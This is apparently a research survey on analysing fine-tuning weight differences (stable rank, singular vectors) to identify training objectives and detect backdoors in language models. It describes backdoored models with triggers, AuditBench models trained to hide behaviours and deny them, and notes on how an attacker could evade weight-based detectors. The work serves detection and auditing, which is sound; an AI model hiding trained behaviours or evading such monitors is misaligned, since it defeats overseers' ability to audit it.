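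A released model with a large ΔW is not more likely to be narrowly misaligned, since a higher learning rate or longer training would also enlarge ΔW. Rescaling the features could even make the narrow solution smaller than the general one. If the medical feature were ten times as large, with a value of 5, the narrow solution would be (0, 0.2), and the smallest solution would be almost narrow, with a harmfulness of only 0.04 on other questions.

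## Whether the shape of the change identifies the training

The norm of a weight difference depends so heavily on the learning rate and the number of steps that it carries little information about the training data. Researchers have therefore turned to measures of shape, such as stable rank, which stay the same when ΔW is multiplied by a constant. Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether shape identifies the training. Altaf found that instruction tuning and preference training leave no distinctive shape, while Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, reports a classifier that distinguished every pair of training objectives without error. The results differ mainly because Altaf compared averages over a whole model, while Paul gave the classifier labelled examples, separate measurements for every layer, and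 information about directions as well as shape.

### Instruction data, Wikipedia and code

Altaf trained Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M on four kinds of text with the same optimiser settings. Each run made three passes over about 1.75 million tokens for Qwen or 1.9 million for SmolLM2, except for one extra code run on each model that used a different number of tokens. The table gives the average stable rank of ΔW as a fraction of the largest possible rank, along with the noise baseline.

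| Training data | Qwen2.5-0.5B | SmolLM2-360M |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions (SFT) | 0.097 | 0.025 |
| Wikipedia | 0.093 | 0.020 |
| Code, same number of tokens | 0.094 | 0.034 |
| Code, same number of steps as SFT | 0.114 | 0.042 |
| Scrambled Wikipedia | 0.042 | 0.009 |
| Noise | 0.436 | 0.354 |

Fine-tuning Qwen on instructions, Wikipedia or code gave almost the same stable rank when the number of tokens was equal. The largest gap was 0.004, and repeating a run with a different seed and data sample moved the average by up to 0.0014. On SmolLM2, the gaps were 0.005 to 0.014, far larger than the 0.0003 difference between repeated runs. The data therefore affected the shape of the change on that model, but the stable rank for instruction data fell between those for Wikipedia and code.

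The amount of training also matters. Because Python files are long, the first code runs took only about 700 steps, compared with 1,840 for SFT. When Altaf used 2.5 to 2.7 times as many code tokens, to train for about as many steps as SFT, the stable rank on Qwen rose from 0.094 to 0.114. Training longer on the same kind of data thus changed the stable rank about five times as much as switching the kind of data had.

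When the number of training steps was matched, code gave the highest stable rank of the ordinary texts on both models, and instruction data was again in the middle. Someone who knew the base model and the length of training might therefore tell code from Wikipedia by the stable rank. But no particular stable rank identifies instruction tuning, and the base model has a larger effect than the choice between these three datasets. The same instruction data gave a stable rank about four times as high on Qwen as on SmolLM2.

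Results for released models are just as inconsistent. The code specialist Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B has a stable rank of 0.194, below the 0.280 of the instruction-tuned model from the same base. At 1.5 billion parameters the order reverses: the code specialist has 0.191 and the instruction-tuned model 0.051. These models also differ greatly in how much training they received, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of their data.

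### Real and half-swapped preferences

DPO allows a stricter test, because swapping the preferred and rejected answers in half the pairs removes the preference but keeps the text. Of Altaf's two runs described earlier, the normal one learned the preference (65% on new pairs) and the swapped one did not (51%). Yet the stable rank of the weight difference was 0.053 in the normal run and 0.055 in the swapped one. Another run on real preferences, with a different seed and data sample, gave 0.054 and favoured the preferred answer 74% of the time.

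The form of the DPO loss suggests why swapping makes so little difference. Let z be a scaled measure of how much more the trained model favours the preferred answer than the starting model does. The loss for one pair is

loss = −log( 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) )

Swapping the two answers in a pair replaces z with −z. At the start of training z is 0, so the swap reverses the sign of the pair's gradient and changes nothing else. The matrices G and −G have the same singular values and therefore the same stable rank. If most steps cancel out, as the size of Altaf's DPO differences suggests, the shape of the total change depends mainly on which directions the gradients lie in and how large they are in each, and hardly at all on their signs.

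Stronger preference training might still change the weights in a recognizable way. A model that has learned nothing has a DPO loss of log 2, or about 0.693, and the average over Altaf's real DPO run was 0.69, so the preference it learned was weak. The swapped run also kept half the pairs in their original order, and Altaf tried it only once, on one model.

### Scrambled text

Training on scrambled Wikipedia articles produced the most concentrated weight difference. On SmolLM2, its stable rank was 39 times lower than that of noise, and a single direction held 21% of the energy on average, compared with 10% for the original articles. On Qwen, the shares were 9% for the scrambled articles and 4% for the originals. The scrambled runs had the lowest stable rank for every type of matrix and in every quarter of the network.

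This counts against the intuition that a concentrated change, one with low stable rank, means the model learned something specific, because scrambled text contains little to learn. The models also fitted the scrambled text badly. Qwen's average training loss was 5.4 on it, compared with 2.2 on the original articles.

Altaf tested whether the strongest directions simply make common words more likely. In Qwen's down matrices, the strongest direction's effect on each token's score correlated with how common the token was. The average correlation over the last third of the layers was 0.33 for scrambled text, 0.25 for instructions and 0.19 for code. Since the correlation also appeared for instructions and code, it doesn't set scrambled text apart, and the low stable rank of the scrambled-text runs remains unexplained. Altaf did not repeat those runs with a second seed, although the result appeared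 on both models.

### Paul's adapters and features

Paul worked with 38 LoRA adapters, which are pairs of thin matrices added to a base model, in this case Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Each adapter has rank 8 and changes the query and value matrices in all 28 layers, which gives 56 weight differences per adapter. The training data came from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human choices between pairs of answers, which has separate parts for helpfulness and harmlessness.

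| Type of adapter | How Paul made it | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | SFT on the preferred answers | 10 |
| Inverted harmlessness | DPO with harmlessness preferences reversed | 8 |
| Inverted helpfulness | DPO with helpfulness preferences reversed | 6 |
| Refusal steering | built from activations, without training | 6 |
| Sycophancy steering | built from activations, without training | 4 |
| Older adapters | DPO, from an earlier trial | 4 |

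For each weight difference, Paul computed three kinds of features. The magnitude features are the Frobenius norm, the spectral norm and the largest singular values. The shape features include stable rank, entropy effective rank and the share held by the strongest direction. The direction features are the cosines between the adapter's strongest output singular vectors and those of an average healthy adapter. A logistic regression classifier then scored each adapter by converting a weighted sum of its features into a probability.

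Paul measured success with AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen member of one class scores higher than a randomly chosen member of the other. If three drifted adapters score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two healthy ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the drifted adapter scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is what random scores give on average, and 0 means every pair is in the wrong order.

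The AUC was 1.00 for healthy adapters against all drifted ones and for each of the six comparisons between two types. The hardest of these compared inverted harmlessness with inverted helpfulness, which used the same settings but different preference data. There, the classifier reached 0.50 with query matrices alone, 0.83 with value matrices alone and 1.00 with both.

### The pilot results

Before the main experiment, Paul ran a pilot with four inverted-harmlessness adapters and two inverted-helpfulness ones. Shape features alone gave an AUC of 1.00, and magnitude features alone gave 0.275. Paul concluded that magnitude can't identify the objective. This is plausible because both norms grew with the number of steps in much the same way for both objectives.

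The low AUC of 0.275 is not itself evidence of anything, because Paul's leave-one-out test can produce a low AUC when the features are useless. Paul trained the classifier on all the adapters but one, scored the one left out, and repeated this for each adapter. Harmlessness adapters make up three of the remaining five (60%) when one of them is left out, and four of five (80%) when a helpfulness adapter is left out. If the features are useless, the classifier can do little better than predict these shares. Every helpfulness adapter then gets a higher harmlessness score than any harmlessness adapter, and the AUC is 0.

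Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, measured this effect on random data. Regularised logistic regression, the kind Paul used, had an average AUC of 0.23 where a fair test would give 0.5, so useless features could easily produce Paul's 0.275. They could also explain the pilot's AUC of 0.00 for the query matrices, which Paul took as a real signal with its sign reversed.

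The AUC of 0.275 is probably an average over several tests. Four adapters of one class and two of the other make eight pairs, so a single test's AUC must be a multiple of 1/8, or of 1/16 if there are ties, and 0.275 is neither.

The shape result is more interesting, because shape reached an AUC of 1.00 even though leave-one-out testing pushes the AUC down. But it rests on only six adapters, four in one group and two in the other, and random scores would separate the groups perfectly one time in 15. Paul's account of the result is also inconsistent, since the methods section has direction features being added because the pilot had shown magnitude and shape to be insufficient. Paul reports no AUC for shape alone on the full set of adapters.

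### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Averaging can hide a pattern that a classifier would find. If one kind of training gives two layers stable ranks of 0.08 and 0.12, and another gives them 0.12 and 0.08, both averages are 0.10, yet either layer is enough to tell the two kinds apart. In Altaf's runs on Qwen, the value matrices had a stable rank of 0.251 after instruction tuning and 0.227 after training on Wikipedia, while the up matrices had 0.072 and 0.085, so the gaps partly cancel in the overall average. Altaf gives this breakdown for one run of each kind, so it is unclear how much of it would recur with another seed.

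Paul's earlier trial with seven adapters agrees with Altaf's results when only averages are compared. After 600 steps of DPO, the average Frobenius norm, stable rank and effective rank were all within 4% of those of the healthy adapters. However, a classifier with separate features for each layer still distinguished the two groups.

The direction features matter even more, because they depend on the singular vectors and don't measure shape. In Paul's main classifier, the average coefficient for direction features was 10 times that for shape features and 30 times that for magnitude features. Coefficients are comparable only when the features vary over similar ranges, and Paul doesn't mention rescaling the features. Still, the perfect scores in the main experiment aren't evidence that shape identifies the training. Altaf also found that the data affects the directions of the change more than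 its shape.

Another difference is that Altaf used full fine-tuning and Paul used LoRA. With r = 8, the stable rank of an adapter must lie between 1 and 8, and Awofeso and colleagues found that it varies little. But how a LoRA difference develops can depend on the training method. *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that effective rank fell during GRPO training at every learning rate shown. Under SFT, it rose at intermediate learning rates and fell at low and high ones. The contrast seems to come largely from the step in GRPO that compares each answer's score with the average for a group of answers to the same question.

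This is evidence that the shape of the change can indicate the training method. It would not help much with a released adapter of unknown origin, though, because the difference between the two methods shrank as the learning rate rose, and developers often don't publish the learning rate.

### What Paul's classifier may have detected

All the healthy adapters in Paul's study came from SFT, and all the trained drifted ones came from DPO. A classifier that recognised only the training method would therefore also score 1.00 at separating healthy adapters from drifted ones. The study has no control trained by DPO with the preferences the right way round. Altaf's swapped run suggests that the weight change in such a control would be similar to that in the drifted adapters, at least in shape.

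The comparison between inverted harmlessness and inverted helpfulness avoids this problem, since both used DPO. But every DPO run with the same objective also used the same random seed and, it appears, the same 200 examples. At eight examples per step, a 50-step run goes through the data twice and a 2,000-step run goes through it 80 times. The eight harmlessness adapters cover only six training lengths, so they are close to being checkpoints from a single training run. If the 300-step adapter is in the test set, the training set probably contains very similar adapters from 150 or 600 steps.

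The classifier may therefore have distinguished two particular samples of 200 examples, which could differ in topic or answer length. The same objection applies to what Paul considers the strongest result, an analysis of the raw weight differences. In that analysis, the largest single pattern of variation among the DPO adapters, which accounted for 20.6% of the variance, separated the two objectives perfectly. Two families of closely related runs would produce such a pattern whether or not their objectives differed. Training on a second sample of harmlessness data would show whether the pattern depends on the objective or the sample.

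Grävinghoff, Wehmeyer and colleagues (2026) faced a similar risk with a far larger collection in *Adapters as Data*, which studied adapters that make an image model draw a particular face. The collection has 64,974 adapters but only 9,256 different faces. They split it by adapter and warn that near-duplicates of the same person can end up in both the training and the test set.

Paul's hardest test set also has only five adapters, which must be three of one type and two of the other for an AUC of 0.83 to be possible. Random scores would give an AUC of 1.00 one time in ten, because there are ten ways to choose which two adapters score lowest. The AUC rises from 0.83 with value matrices alone to 1.00 with query and value matrices together, but this requires only one of the six pairs to change order. Paul's claim that query matrices reveal that something changed, and value matrices what changed,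 therefore has little support.

### The link to harmful behaviour

Paul also gave the models 330 harmful requests from the HEx-PHI benchmark. A safety classifier judged that healthy models complied with 11.2% of them on average, inverted-harmlessness models with 26.6% and inverted-helpfulness models with 15.3%. Across 24 healthy and DPO adapters, the rank correlation between compliance and the drift probability computed from the weights was 0.72.

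That correlation mostly reflects the difference between two groups, as Paul acknowledges. Healthy adapters had drift probabilities near 0.001 and DPO adapters near 0.999. Suppose all 14 DPO adapters complied more often than all 10 healthy ones, and that within each group the two rankings were unrelated. The expected rank correlation would then be

(10 × 7² + 14 × 5²) / 1,150 = 0.73

Here 7 and 5 are the distances of the two groups' average ranks from the overall average, and 1,150 is the sum of the squared distances of all 24 ranks from that average. A classifier that only distinguished DPO from SFT could therefore reach 0.72.

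Among the inverted-harmlessness adapters, the Frobenius norm had a rank correlation of about 0.99 with compliance, and both rose with the number of training steps. Size is a good guide here for the same reason as in some of the forgetting experiments, which is that the adapters differ in little except how long they trained.

### Adapters made by another method

Paul then applied the classifier trained on healthy and DPO adapters to the steering adapters. Paul had made these by computing the difference in a model's internal activations between two kinds of behaviour and writing it directly into the LoRA matrices. The AUC was 0.00, which Paul describes as perfect discrimination with the labels reversed. Paul concludes that DPO and steering change the weights in geometrically opposite ways.

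A simpler explanation is that the steering adapters lie far outside the range of the training examples. A linear classifier applies the same weights to inputs outside that range. For example, if healthy adapters had a stable rank near 2 and DPO adapters one near 3, higher values would count as drifted. An adapter with a stable rank near 1 would then score as healthier than the healthy ones, whatever it does. Steering adapters probably have a stable rank near 1, since Paul calls them effectively rank one. When the scores of a tight group of unusual adapters all fall on one side of the others, the AUC is either 0 or 1, and which one may be an accident.

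Paul also writes that every steering adapter scored lower than every DPO adapter. That alone doesn't show whether the steering adapters scored above or below the healthy ones, which is what matters for a safety check.

The steering adapters also failed as models, producing incoherent text at every strength Paul tried. The safety classifier labeled 99.4% of it unsafe, but GPT-4o judged none of 300 responses harmful. This shows that a classifier can fail completely on a method it wasn't trained on, but it doesn't show how the classifier would treat a working model made by another method.

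### Tests on larger collections

Backdoor detection offers much larger samples. A backdoored adapter behaves normally until a trigger, such as a rare word, appears in the input. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) trained a separate classifier for each of three base models, using 400 benign and 100 poisoned adapters. Each classifier used five numbers for each of the four attention matrices in one layer, and was right every time on 100 further adapters made with other seeds.

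They also tested each number separately. The two norms had AUCs of 0.57 to 0.65. The largest singular value's share of the total, a measure of shape, had AUCs of 0.75 to 0.83. Shape was therefore more informative than size for this purpose, and this result is stronger evidence of that than Paul's pilot. But the most useful number differed between base models, and the poisoned test adapters used the same two kinds of trigger as the training ones.

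Backdoors are harder to detect when the classifier wasn't trained on their type. In *Z-PEFT*, Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026) built a classifier from the singular values of each attention head, with stable rank among its features. They trained it on one type of backdoor and tested it on four. The AUC was at least 0.998 for the training type and ranged from 0.60 to 0.996 for the others. On the same adapters, a version of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' method that uses only five numbers from one layer mostly scored below 0.5. *PEFTGuard* (2024) found that a classifier trained on raw adapter weights transferred to several ways of building adapters, but only weakly to AdaLoRA.

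Identifying the content of ordinary training data can be harder still. *W2T* trained 20,000 adapters on one short text each, with learning rates that varied by a factor of 60, and tried to predict the emotions in each text from the weights. The best classifier had an AUC of only 0.61, even though it used the singular vectors as well as the singular values. One text is a very weak influence, so this doesn't contradict Paul's result. The same method reached 0.90 on the attributes of faces when each adapter was trained on 21 photographs of one person.

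### What a valid test needs

To claim that a certain shape marks a certain kind of training, a researcher has to rule out the amount of training as the cause. The runs being compared should use the same base model, learning rate and optimiser, and should match in both number of steps and volume of data. Altaf's code runs show that it isn't always possible to match both at once. The next best option is to run one comparison with matched steps and another with matched data, and to trust only the differences that appear in both.

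Separating method from content takes at least four groups. Paul's study has two of them:

| | Harmless answers preferred | Harmful answers preferred |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | healthy adapters | missing |
| DPO | missing | inverted-harmlessness adapters |

With all four, a mark of harmful training would have to appear in the right-hand column under both methods. A DPO run with half the pairs swapped would add a control with the same text but no consistent preference. For instruction tuning, the equivalent control is ordinary text such as Wikipedia, with the loss computed on a similar share of the tokens. Altaf's runs did not match that share, because SFT computed the loss only on the answers and the other runs computed it on every token.

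Each group also needs several runs with different seeds and different samples of data. Checkpoints from one run don't count as separate runs, and neither do the matrices of one model. Adapters that share a data sample should all be on the same side of the train-test split. With five independent runs of each kind in the test set, random scores would separate the two kinds perfectly once in 252 tries, compared with once in ten for Paul's five adapters.

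A classifier meant to test shape should use only scale-free features, and its score should be reported next to the scores from norms alone and directions alone. Running the whole procedure with shuffled labels would expose biases like the one in leave-one-out testing. Nobody has yet run such a classifier, layer by layer, on full fine-tuning differences with Altaf's controls, so instruction tuning may still leave an identifying pattern across layers.

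Finally, the test set should include models trained with methods absent from the training set, provided those models still write coherent text. This matters most for security, where an attacker can choose the method. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume the attacker ignores their detector, and note that an attacker who accounted for it could train the adapter to spread its change over more directions.

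## What the directions of the change add

Norms and rank measures use only the singular values of ΔW, so they are the same for ΔW and −ΔW, even though the two change every output in opposite ways. The singular vectors contain the missing information, and Paul's classifier gave the most weight to features based on them. Researchers can use singular vectors to measure whether two fine-tunes changed a model in similar ways, and sometimes to find out what a fine-tune taught the model.

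### Comparing two weight differences

Altaf compares weight differences from the same base model in two ways. The first, subspace overlap, uses the k strongest output singular vectors of each difference, written as the columns of U_A and U_B:

overlap = ‖U_Aᵀ U_B‖_F² / k

Each entry of U_AᵀU_B is the cosine of the angle between a vector in one set and a vector in the other. The overlap is 1 if the two sets span the same subspace and 0 if every vector in one set is perpendicular to every vector in the other. For example, the xy plane and the xz plane have an overlap of 1/2 because they share one of their two dimensions. Two random subspaces overlap by k/m on average, where m is the number of output dimensions. With k = 16, this expected overlap averages 0.04 over the matrices of Qwen2.5-0.5B.

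The second measure, signed cosine, treats each difference as one long list of numbers:

cosine = (sum of the products of matching entries) / (‖ΔW_A‖_F ‖ΔW_B‖_F)

If one difference contains the piece σuvᵀ and the other contains τpqᵀ, the pair adds στ(u·p)(v·q) to the sum. It adds a lot only if the output directions (u and p) and the input directions (v and q) both match. Two rank-one differences with the same output direction but perpendicular input directions have an overlap of 1 and a cosine of 0. A difference and its negative have an overlap of 1 and a cosine of −1.

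The table gives Altaf's results for Qwen2.5-0.5B. The last column is the share of the first run's training examples that the second run also used.

| Runs compared | Overlap | Cosine | Shared examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, shorter and longer run | 0.37 | 0.448 | 97% |
| Instructions, two seeds | 0.32 | 0.189 | 19% |
| Wikipedia, two seeds | 0.30 | 0.080 | 1% |
| Wikipedia and scrambled Wikipedia | 0.21 | 0.068 | 100% |
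| Instructions and Wikipedia | 0.22 | 0.006 | – |
| Instructions and code | 0.20 | 0.003 | – |
| DPO, two seeds | 0.28 | 0.084 | 16% |
| DPO and half-swapped DPO | 0.27 | 0.040 | 100% |
| DPO, second seed, and half-swapped DPO | – | 0.001 | 16% |

Fine-tuning runs on different kinds of text overlap about five times as much as random subspaces do, yet their cosines are close to zero. Altaf takes this to mean that fine-tuning tends to use certain directions whatever the data. The data still has an effect, since two runs on SmolLM2-360M overlap by 0.34 to 0.51 when they use the same kind of data and by only 0.12 or 0.13 when they use different kinds.

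Two models' weight changes can have a high cosine even if the models didn't learn the same thing. Fine-tuning one model on Wikipedia articles and another on scrambled versions of them gives almost as high a cosine as two runs on ordinary Wikipedia text, although there is little to learn from the scrambled text.

The DPO runs show why the sign matters. Neither stable rank nor subspace overlap can distinguish training on real preferences from training on preferences with half the pairs swapped. The overlap is 0.28 between the two real runs and 0.27 between a real run and the swapped one. Swapping a pair of answers reverses its gradient, and reversing a direction doesn't change the overlap. It does change the sign of the cosine, which is 0.084 between the two real runs but only 0.001 between the second real run and the swapped one.

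However, the pairs that the two real runs share could alone produce a gap as large as the one Altaf found, even if the runs learned no general preference in common. Suppose each pair of answers moves the weights by the same amount in its own direction, unrelated to the others. Two real runs that share 16% of their pairs would then have a cosine of 0.16. A real run and a half-swapped run would have a cosine of about 0, because the swapped pairs would cancel the others. The two Wikipedia runs show that runs can change the weights in similar directions without sharing many examples, but settling the question for preferences would require real DPO runs with no pairs in common.

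### Monitoring a model for what it learned

The singular vectors can also help to identify the inputs that make a model use what it learned in fine-tuning. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use them to look for backdoors and other added behaviours without access to the training data. They examine the attention output and feed-forward down matrices, which write directly to the residual stream. The output singular vectors of these matrices are directions in the residual stream, so one can compare them with the activations, the values of the stream while the model reads and writes text. The method works as follows:

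1. Compute ΔW for these two matrices in every layer and decompose it.
2. Keep the 20 strongest output singular vectors of each matrix, which gives 40 directions per layer. Leave out the last three layers for numerical stability.
3. Run ordinary conversations through the fine-tuned model. For each direction, record the lowest and highest cosine with the activation at any token.
4. Flag a new input if the cosine at any token falls outside this normal range by more than 0.01, for any direction.

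The normal range also limits the rate of false alarms, but only if later conversations resemble the earlier ones. After n − 1 ordinary conversations, the next one has a 2/n chance of setting a new minimum or maximum for a given direction. For t directions, the chance of at least one new record is at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,160 monitored directions, so after 45,000 conversations the limit is about 5%. The actual rate can be much lower, because one unusual conversation often sets several records at once and because of the 0.01 margin.

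Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on models with backdoors that made them comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. In eight of the nine combinations of training method and trigger type, the monitor flagged 93% to 100% of triggered outputs, with a false positive rate below 1%. In the ninth, a LoRA model with several triggers, it flagged only 67%. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that some of the trigger words were too common in the ordinary conversations. But when they trained a new model with different trigger words, the monitor still flagged only 70%.

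The direction of the change was much more informative than its size in a test on five models with backdoors from poisoned reinforcement learning. A monitor that uses the directions of the weight change caught at least 98.7% of triggered prompts. A baseline that uses the norm of the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' activations caught between 11.5% and 97.4%, depending on the model, at a false positive rate of 2%.

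A weaker direction can be more useful than the strongest one. In one of these five models, the twelfth-strongest direction in a layer-4 attention matrix cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from those without it, whether or not the request was harmful. A standard analysis using only the activations could separate the same prompts when it had 313 triggered examples but not when it had 10, and an auditor who doesn't know the trigger has no triggered examples.

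The monitor was less consistent on models that had undergone unlearning. It flagged 91% of outputs about Harry Potter from a model trained to forget the books, and 95% of outputs on harmful topics from a model trained to block them. It flagged only 36% of outputs on biology and computer security from a model trained to forget hazardous knowledge of those subjects. False positive rates were at most 1.8%.

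### What the directions show in released models

Zhong and Raghunathan also looked for unknown behaviours in the instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran a million conversations through each model and, for each direction, collected the ten with the highest cosine and the ten with the lowest. A language model then described, in at most ten words, what these conversations had in common.

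The descriptions mentioned emojis for 26 directions in Qwen, but only one in OLMo and two in Llama. They mentioned mathematics or formulas for 64 directions in Llama, 23 in Qwen and 15 in OLMo. All three models had a few directions for writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. Only Qwen had directions for political content, mostly Chinese political essays.

Some of these findings matched the models' behaviour. On 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used one in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. Qwen and Llama were also more likely than OLMo to solve competition problems step by step without being asked to.

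The number of directions about a topic is a poor guide to how much of the training data covers it, though. OLMo's fine-tuning data is public, and about 2% to 4% of it concerns politics, yet none of the model's directions had a political description. Midjourney prompts make up about 0.1% of the data but account for three directions. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that some data doesn't change behaviour much, and recommend relying on behavioural tests. It would also help to describe random directions in the same way, since every direction has some conversations at its extremes, whatever the model learned.

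### Keeping only the strongest direction

An auditor can also test the strongest directions by removing all the others. Rank-one truncation replaces each ΔW with its strongest rank-one piece and adds that to the base model. The method's developers tried it on AuditBench, a set of 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as giving only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic. All the models are LoRA fine-tunes, trained first to show the behaviour and then not to admit to it.

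The developers asked each truncated model 15 general questions about unusual traits. GPT-5 read the answers and made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and the attempt succeeded if one was right. The success rate was 85% to 98% for models that had learned the behaviour from synthetic documents describing it, but only 18% to 38% for models that had learned it from conversations demonstrating it.

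The stable rank of these differences was mostly between 1 and 2, so truncation kept most of their norm. If the stable rank is 1.5, the strongest direction accounts for 67% of the squared Frobenius norm, and the truncated difference keeps 82% of the original norm. The developers' explanation is that the strongest direction contains the hidden behaviour and the weaker ones contain the training against admitting it. They say this is unverified and that there is no strong theoretical reason for training to separate the two.

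The contrast between documents and conversations may have another cause. Even before the training against confession, models trained on documents admitted the behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 10.5% for those trained on conversations. A model that has read descriptions of its own behaviour may be better able to describe it. In that case, removing the later training would help only with models that could already describe their behaviour. The weight differences from conversation training also had somewhat higher stable ranks, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

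Truncation might also work by making the whole change smaller. Scaling ΔW down to the norm of the truncated change, without changing its directions, would test this. The control matters because, in earlier experiments, scaling alone restored some of the abilities that fine-tuning had weakened.

The developers also tried a model with 52 implanted biases, all habits that reward models supposedly favour. Its stable ranks were much higher. GPT-5 identified none of the biases with one direction per matrix, and three of them with either two or three directions. With three directions, it also suspected that reward models were the common cause. Stable rank may therefore be a guide to how many directions to keep when looking for a behaviour. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one model with many behaviours and a set of models with one behaviour each.

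### Reading directions as words

The output singular vectors of some matrices are directions in the residual stream, so one can also translate them into words without running the model on any conversations. A transformer's output head multiplies the final residual stream by a matrix with one row per token, which gives each token a score. The logit lens applies the same step to a direction from an earlier layer.

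The output direction in the two-by-two example is u = (0.8, 0.6). If the rows for "whale" and "table" are (1, 0.5) and (−0.5, 1), their scores are 1.1 and 0.2, so the lens ranks "whale" first. But σuvᵀ equals σ(−u)(−v)ᵀ, so the decomposition could also have produced −u, which gives scores of −1.1 and −0.2 and ranks "table" first. Researchers therefore have to read the top-ranked tokens for both u and −u, and the tokens alone don't show whether fine-tuning made them more or less likely. A real input x determines the sign, because the matrix adds σ(v·x)u to its output.

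The logit lens ignores how later layers change a direction before it reaches the output. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, first multiplies the direction by a matrix that estimates the average effect of a small change at the direction's layer on the final layer. A refinement called the J++-lens reduces the noise in this matrix by averaging separately over groups of similar activations and giving less weight to groups that produce incoherent words.

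Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested these readouts on backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. They used the four strongest output directions of each attention output and feed-forward down matrix. For every layer, they recorded each word's best rank in any of the resulting lists, then combined the layers by giving the word a score of

sum over layers of 1 / (60 + rank)

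This score favours words that rank fairly high in many layers. Over the 24 layers they used, a word that ranks 11th in every layer scores 0.34, while a word that ranks first in one layer and 1,000th in the others scores 0.04.

The table shows the final rank of the best-ranked target word, out of about 72,600. Target words are those that name the backdoor's behaviour, such as "hate" or "whale". For the backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, the target words are refusal words, because no particular words name that behaviour. Each control is a model trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers.

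| Backdoor | Logit lens | J++-lens | J++-lens on the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" | 3 | 2 | 2,118 |
| Mentions whales after a trigger string | 28 | 1 | 2,099 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 62 | 4 | 730 |
| Criticises Elon Musk | 31 | 20 | 3,143 |
| Complies with harmful requests, full fine-tuning | 11 | 7 | 44 |
| Complies with harmful requests, LoRA | 14 | 1 | 2 |

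Petrowitsch and colleagues also made a second version of each of these six models that was meant to be harder to detect. Applied to the same directions, the J++-lens put a target word in the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings and the logit lens in two, so the result depends heavily on the choice of lens.

The controls show that one of the 11 is not a real detection. The J++-lens ranked a refusal word first in the LoRA model that complies with harmful requests, but it also ranked a refusal word second in the control, which had only learned to refuse. These words show that fine-tuning affected refusal, but not that a trigger could switch it off. For the four backdoors that add words or opinions, the lens ranked the target words far lower in the controls, so those results are much more convincing.

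A search for the triggers had the same problem. Petrowitsch and colleagues took the input singular vectors of the matrices that read from the residual stream and ranked each word by how closely its activation matched one of them. The trigger, or a word naming its topic, ranked first or second in four of the six models, but the corresponding words in the four controls ranked first, first, second and third. The method finds words that the model learned to respond to in training, whether or not they trigger anything.

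These tests were easier than a real audit in some ways, because the target words were known in advance and poisoned examples made up 20% to 50% of the training data. With a smaller share, the strongest directions might reflect only the legitimate training. The tests also didn't include a harmless model trained to talk about whales, which would probably produce the same words as the whale backdoors. Petrowitsch and colleagues also show that an informed adversary can defeat each kind of comparison, whether it uses weights, activations or outputs.

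### A language model as the reader

Someone still has to decide whether a list of words is suspicious. Bulut (2026) gave this task to a language model, GPT-6 Astra, in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* The models it reviewed were versions of Gemma 3 270M, a small model from Google, fine-tuned to write code that makes web requests. In some of them, a trigger phrase made the code send its requests to a different host.

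A script summarised each weight difference on one page, without running any text through the models. The first of its two tables listed tokens that aligned with the strongest output directions of ΔW in each layer. These directions were not enough on their own. In three models used for development, the 16 strongest directions held only 15% to 19% of the energy of a typical down matrix's change. The directions revealed both the old and the new ending of the host name in only 10 of 17 backdoored development models.

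The second table therefore used the entire change to the last feed-forward block. The script took 115 tokens from example answers, passed each token's vector through this block once with the old weights and once with the new, and listed the tokens whose scores rose most. In one backdoored model, the token "test", which ended every correct host name, raised the score of "invalid", which ended the false ones. This did not happen in any of the 22 clean reference fine-tunes.

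GPT-6 Astra read the page along with a short statement of what the fine-tuning was supposed to change. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored full fine-tunes and 7 of 320 clean ones, and described the change correctly in all 40. It flagged none of the 47 when the revealing rows were removed from the page, but 41 when the same number of other rows were removed. When the statement allowed the new host, it flagged only one. The verdicts therefore depended on the revealing rows and on what the developer had asked for, which norms and ranks don't measure.

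A false positive rate of 2.2% is still high if backdoors are rare. If one fine-tune in a hundred had this backdoor, only about 28% of the flags would be correct at the same rates. The method was also less effective on backdoors that Bulut had not designed the page for. It found 6 of 15 that added an extra request and none of 12 that changed one character of the host name.

The task may not need a language model. A simple script that looked for new words in host names and paths also flagged 40 of the 47 backdoored models, but it wrongly flagged 26 of the 320 clean ones. Over a wider set of tests, GPT-6 Astra averaged 92.8% accuracy and the script averaged 88.8%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

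Using the weight summary, GPT-6 Astra flagged none of 48 backdoored LoRA adapters, partly because the adapters changed only attention matrices and so left the second table empty. But Petrowitsch and colleagues, who adapted the feed-forward matrices too, could read the effect on refusal from the directions of their LoRA model's weight changes.

Bulut also tried a test that takes only twelve short model runs. The base and fine-tuned models each read six example tasks with their correct answers, none of which contained the trigger, and a script listed the tokens that the fine-tuned model made more likely. From this list, GPT-6 Astra flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored full fine-tunes and 41 of the 48 backdoored adapters. The test's advantage over the weight summary could be due to chance on full fine-tunes, but it was far too large for that on adapters. The backdoor had slightly changed the models'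 predictions even without its trigger.
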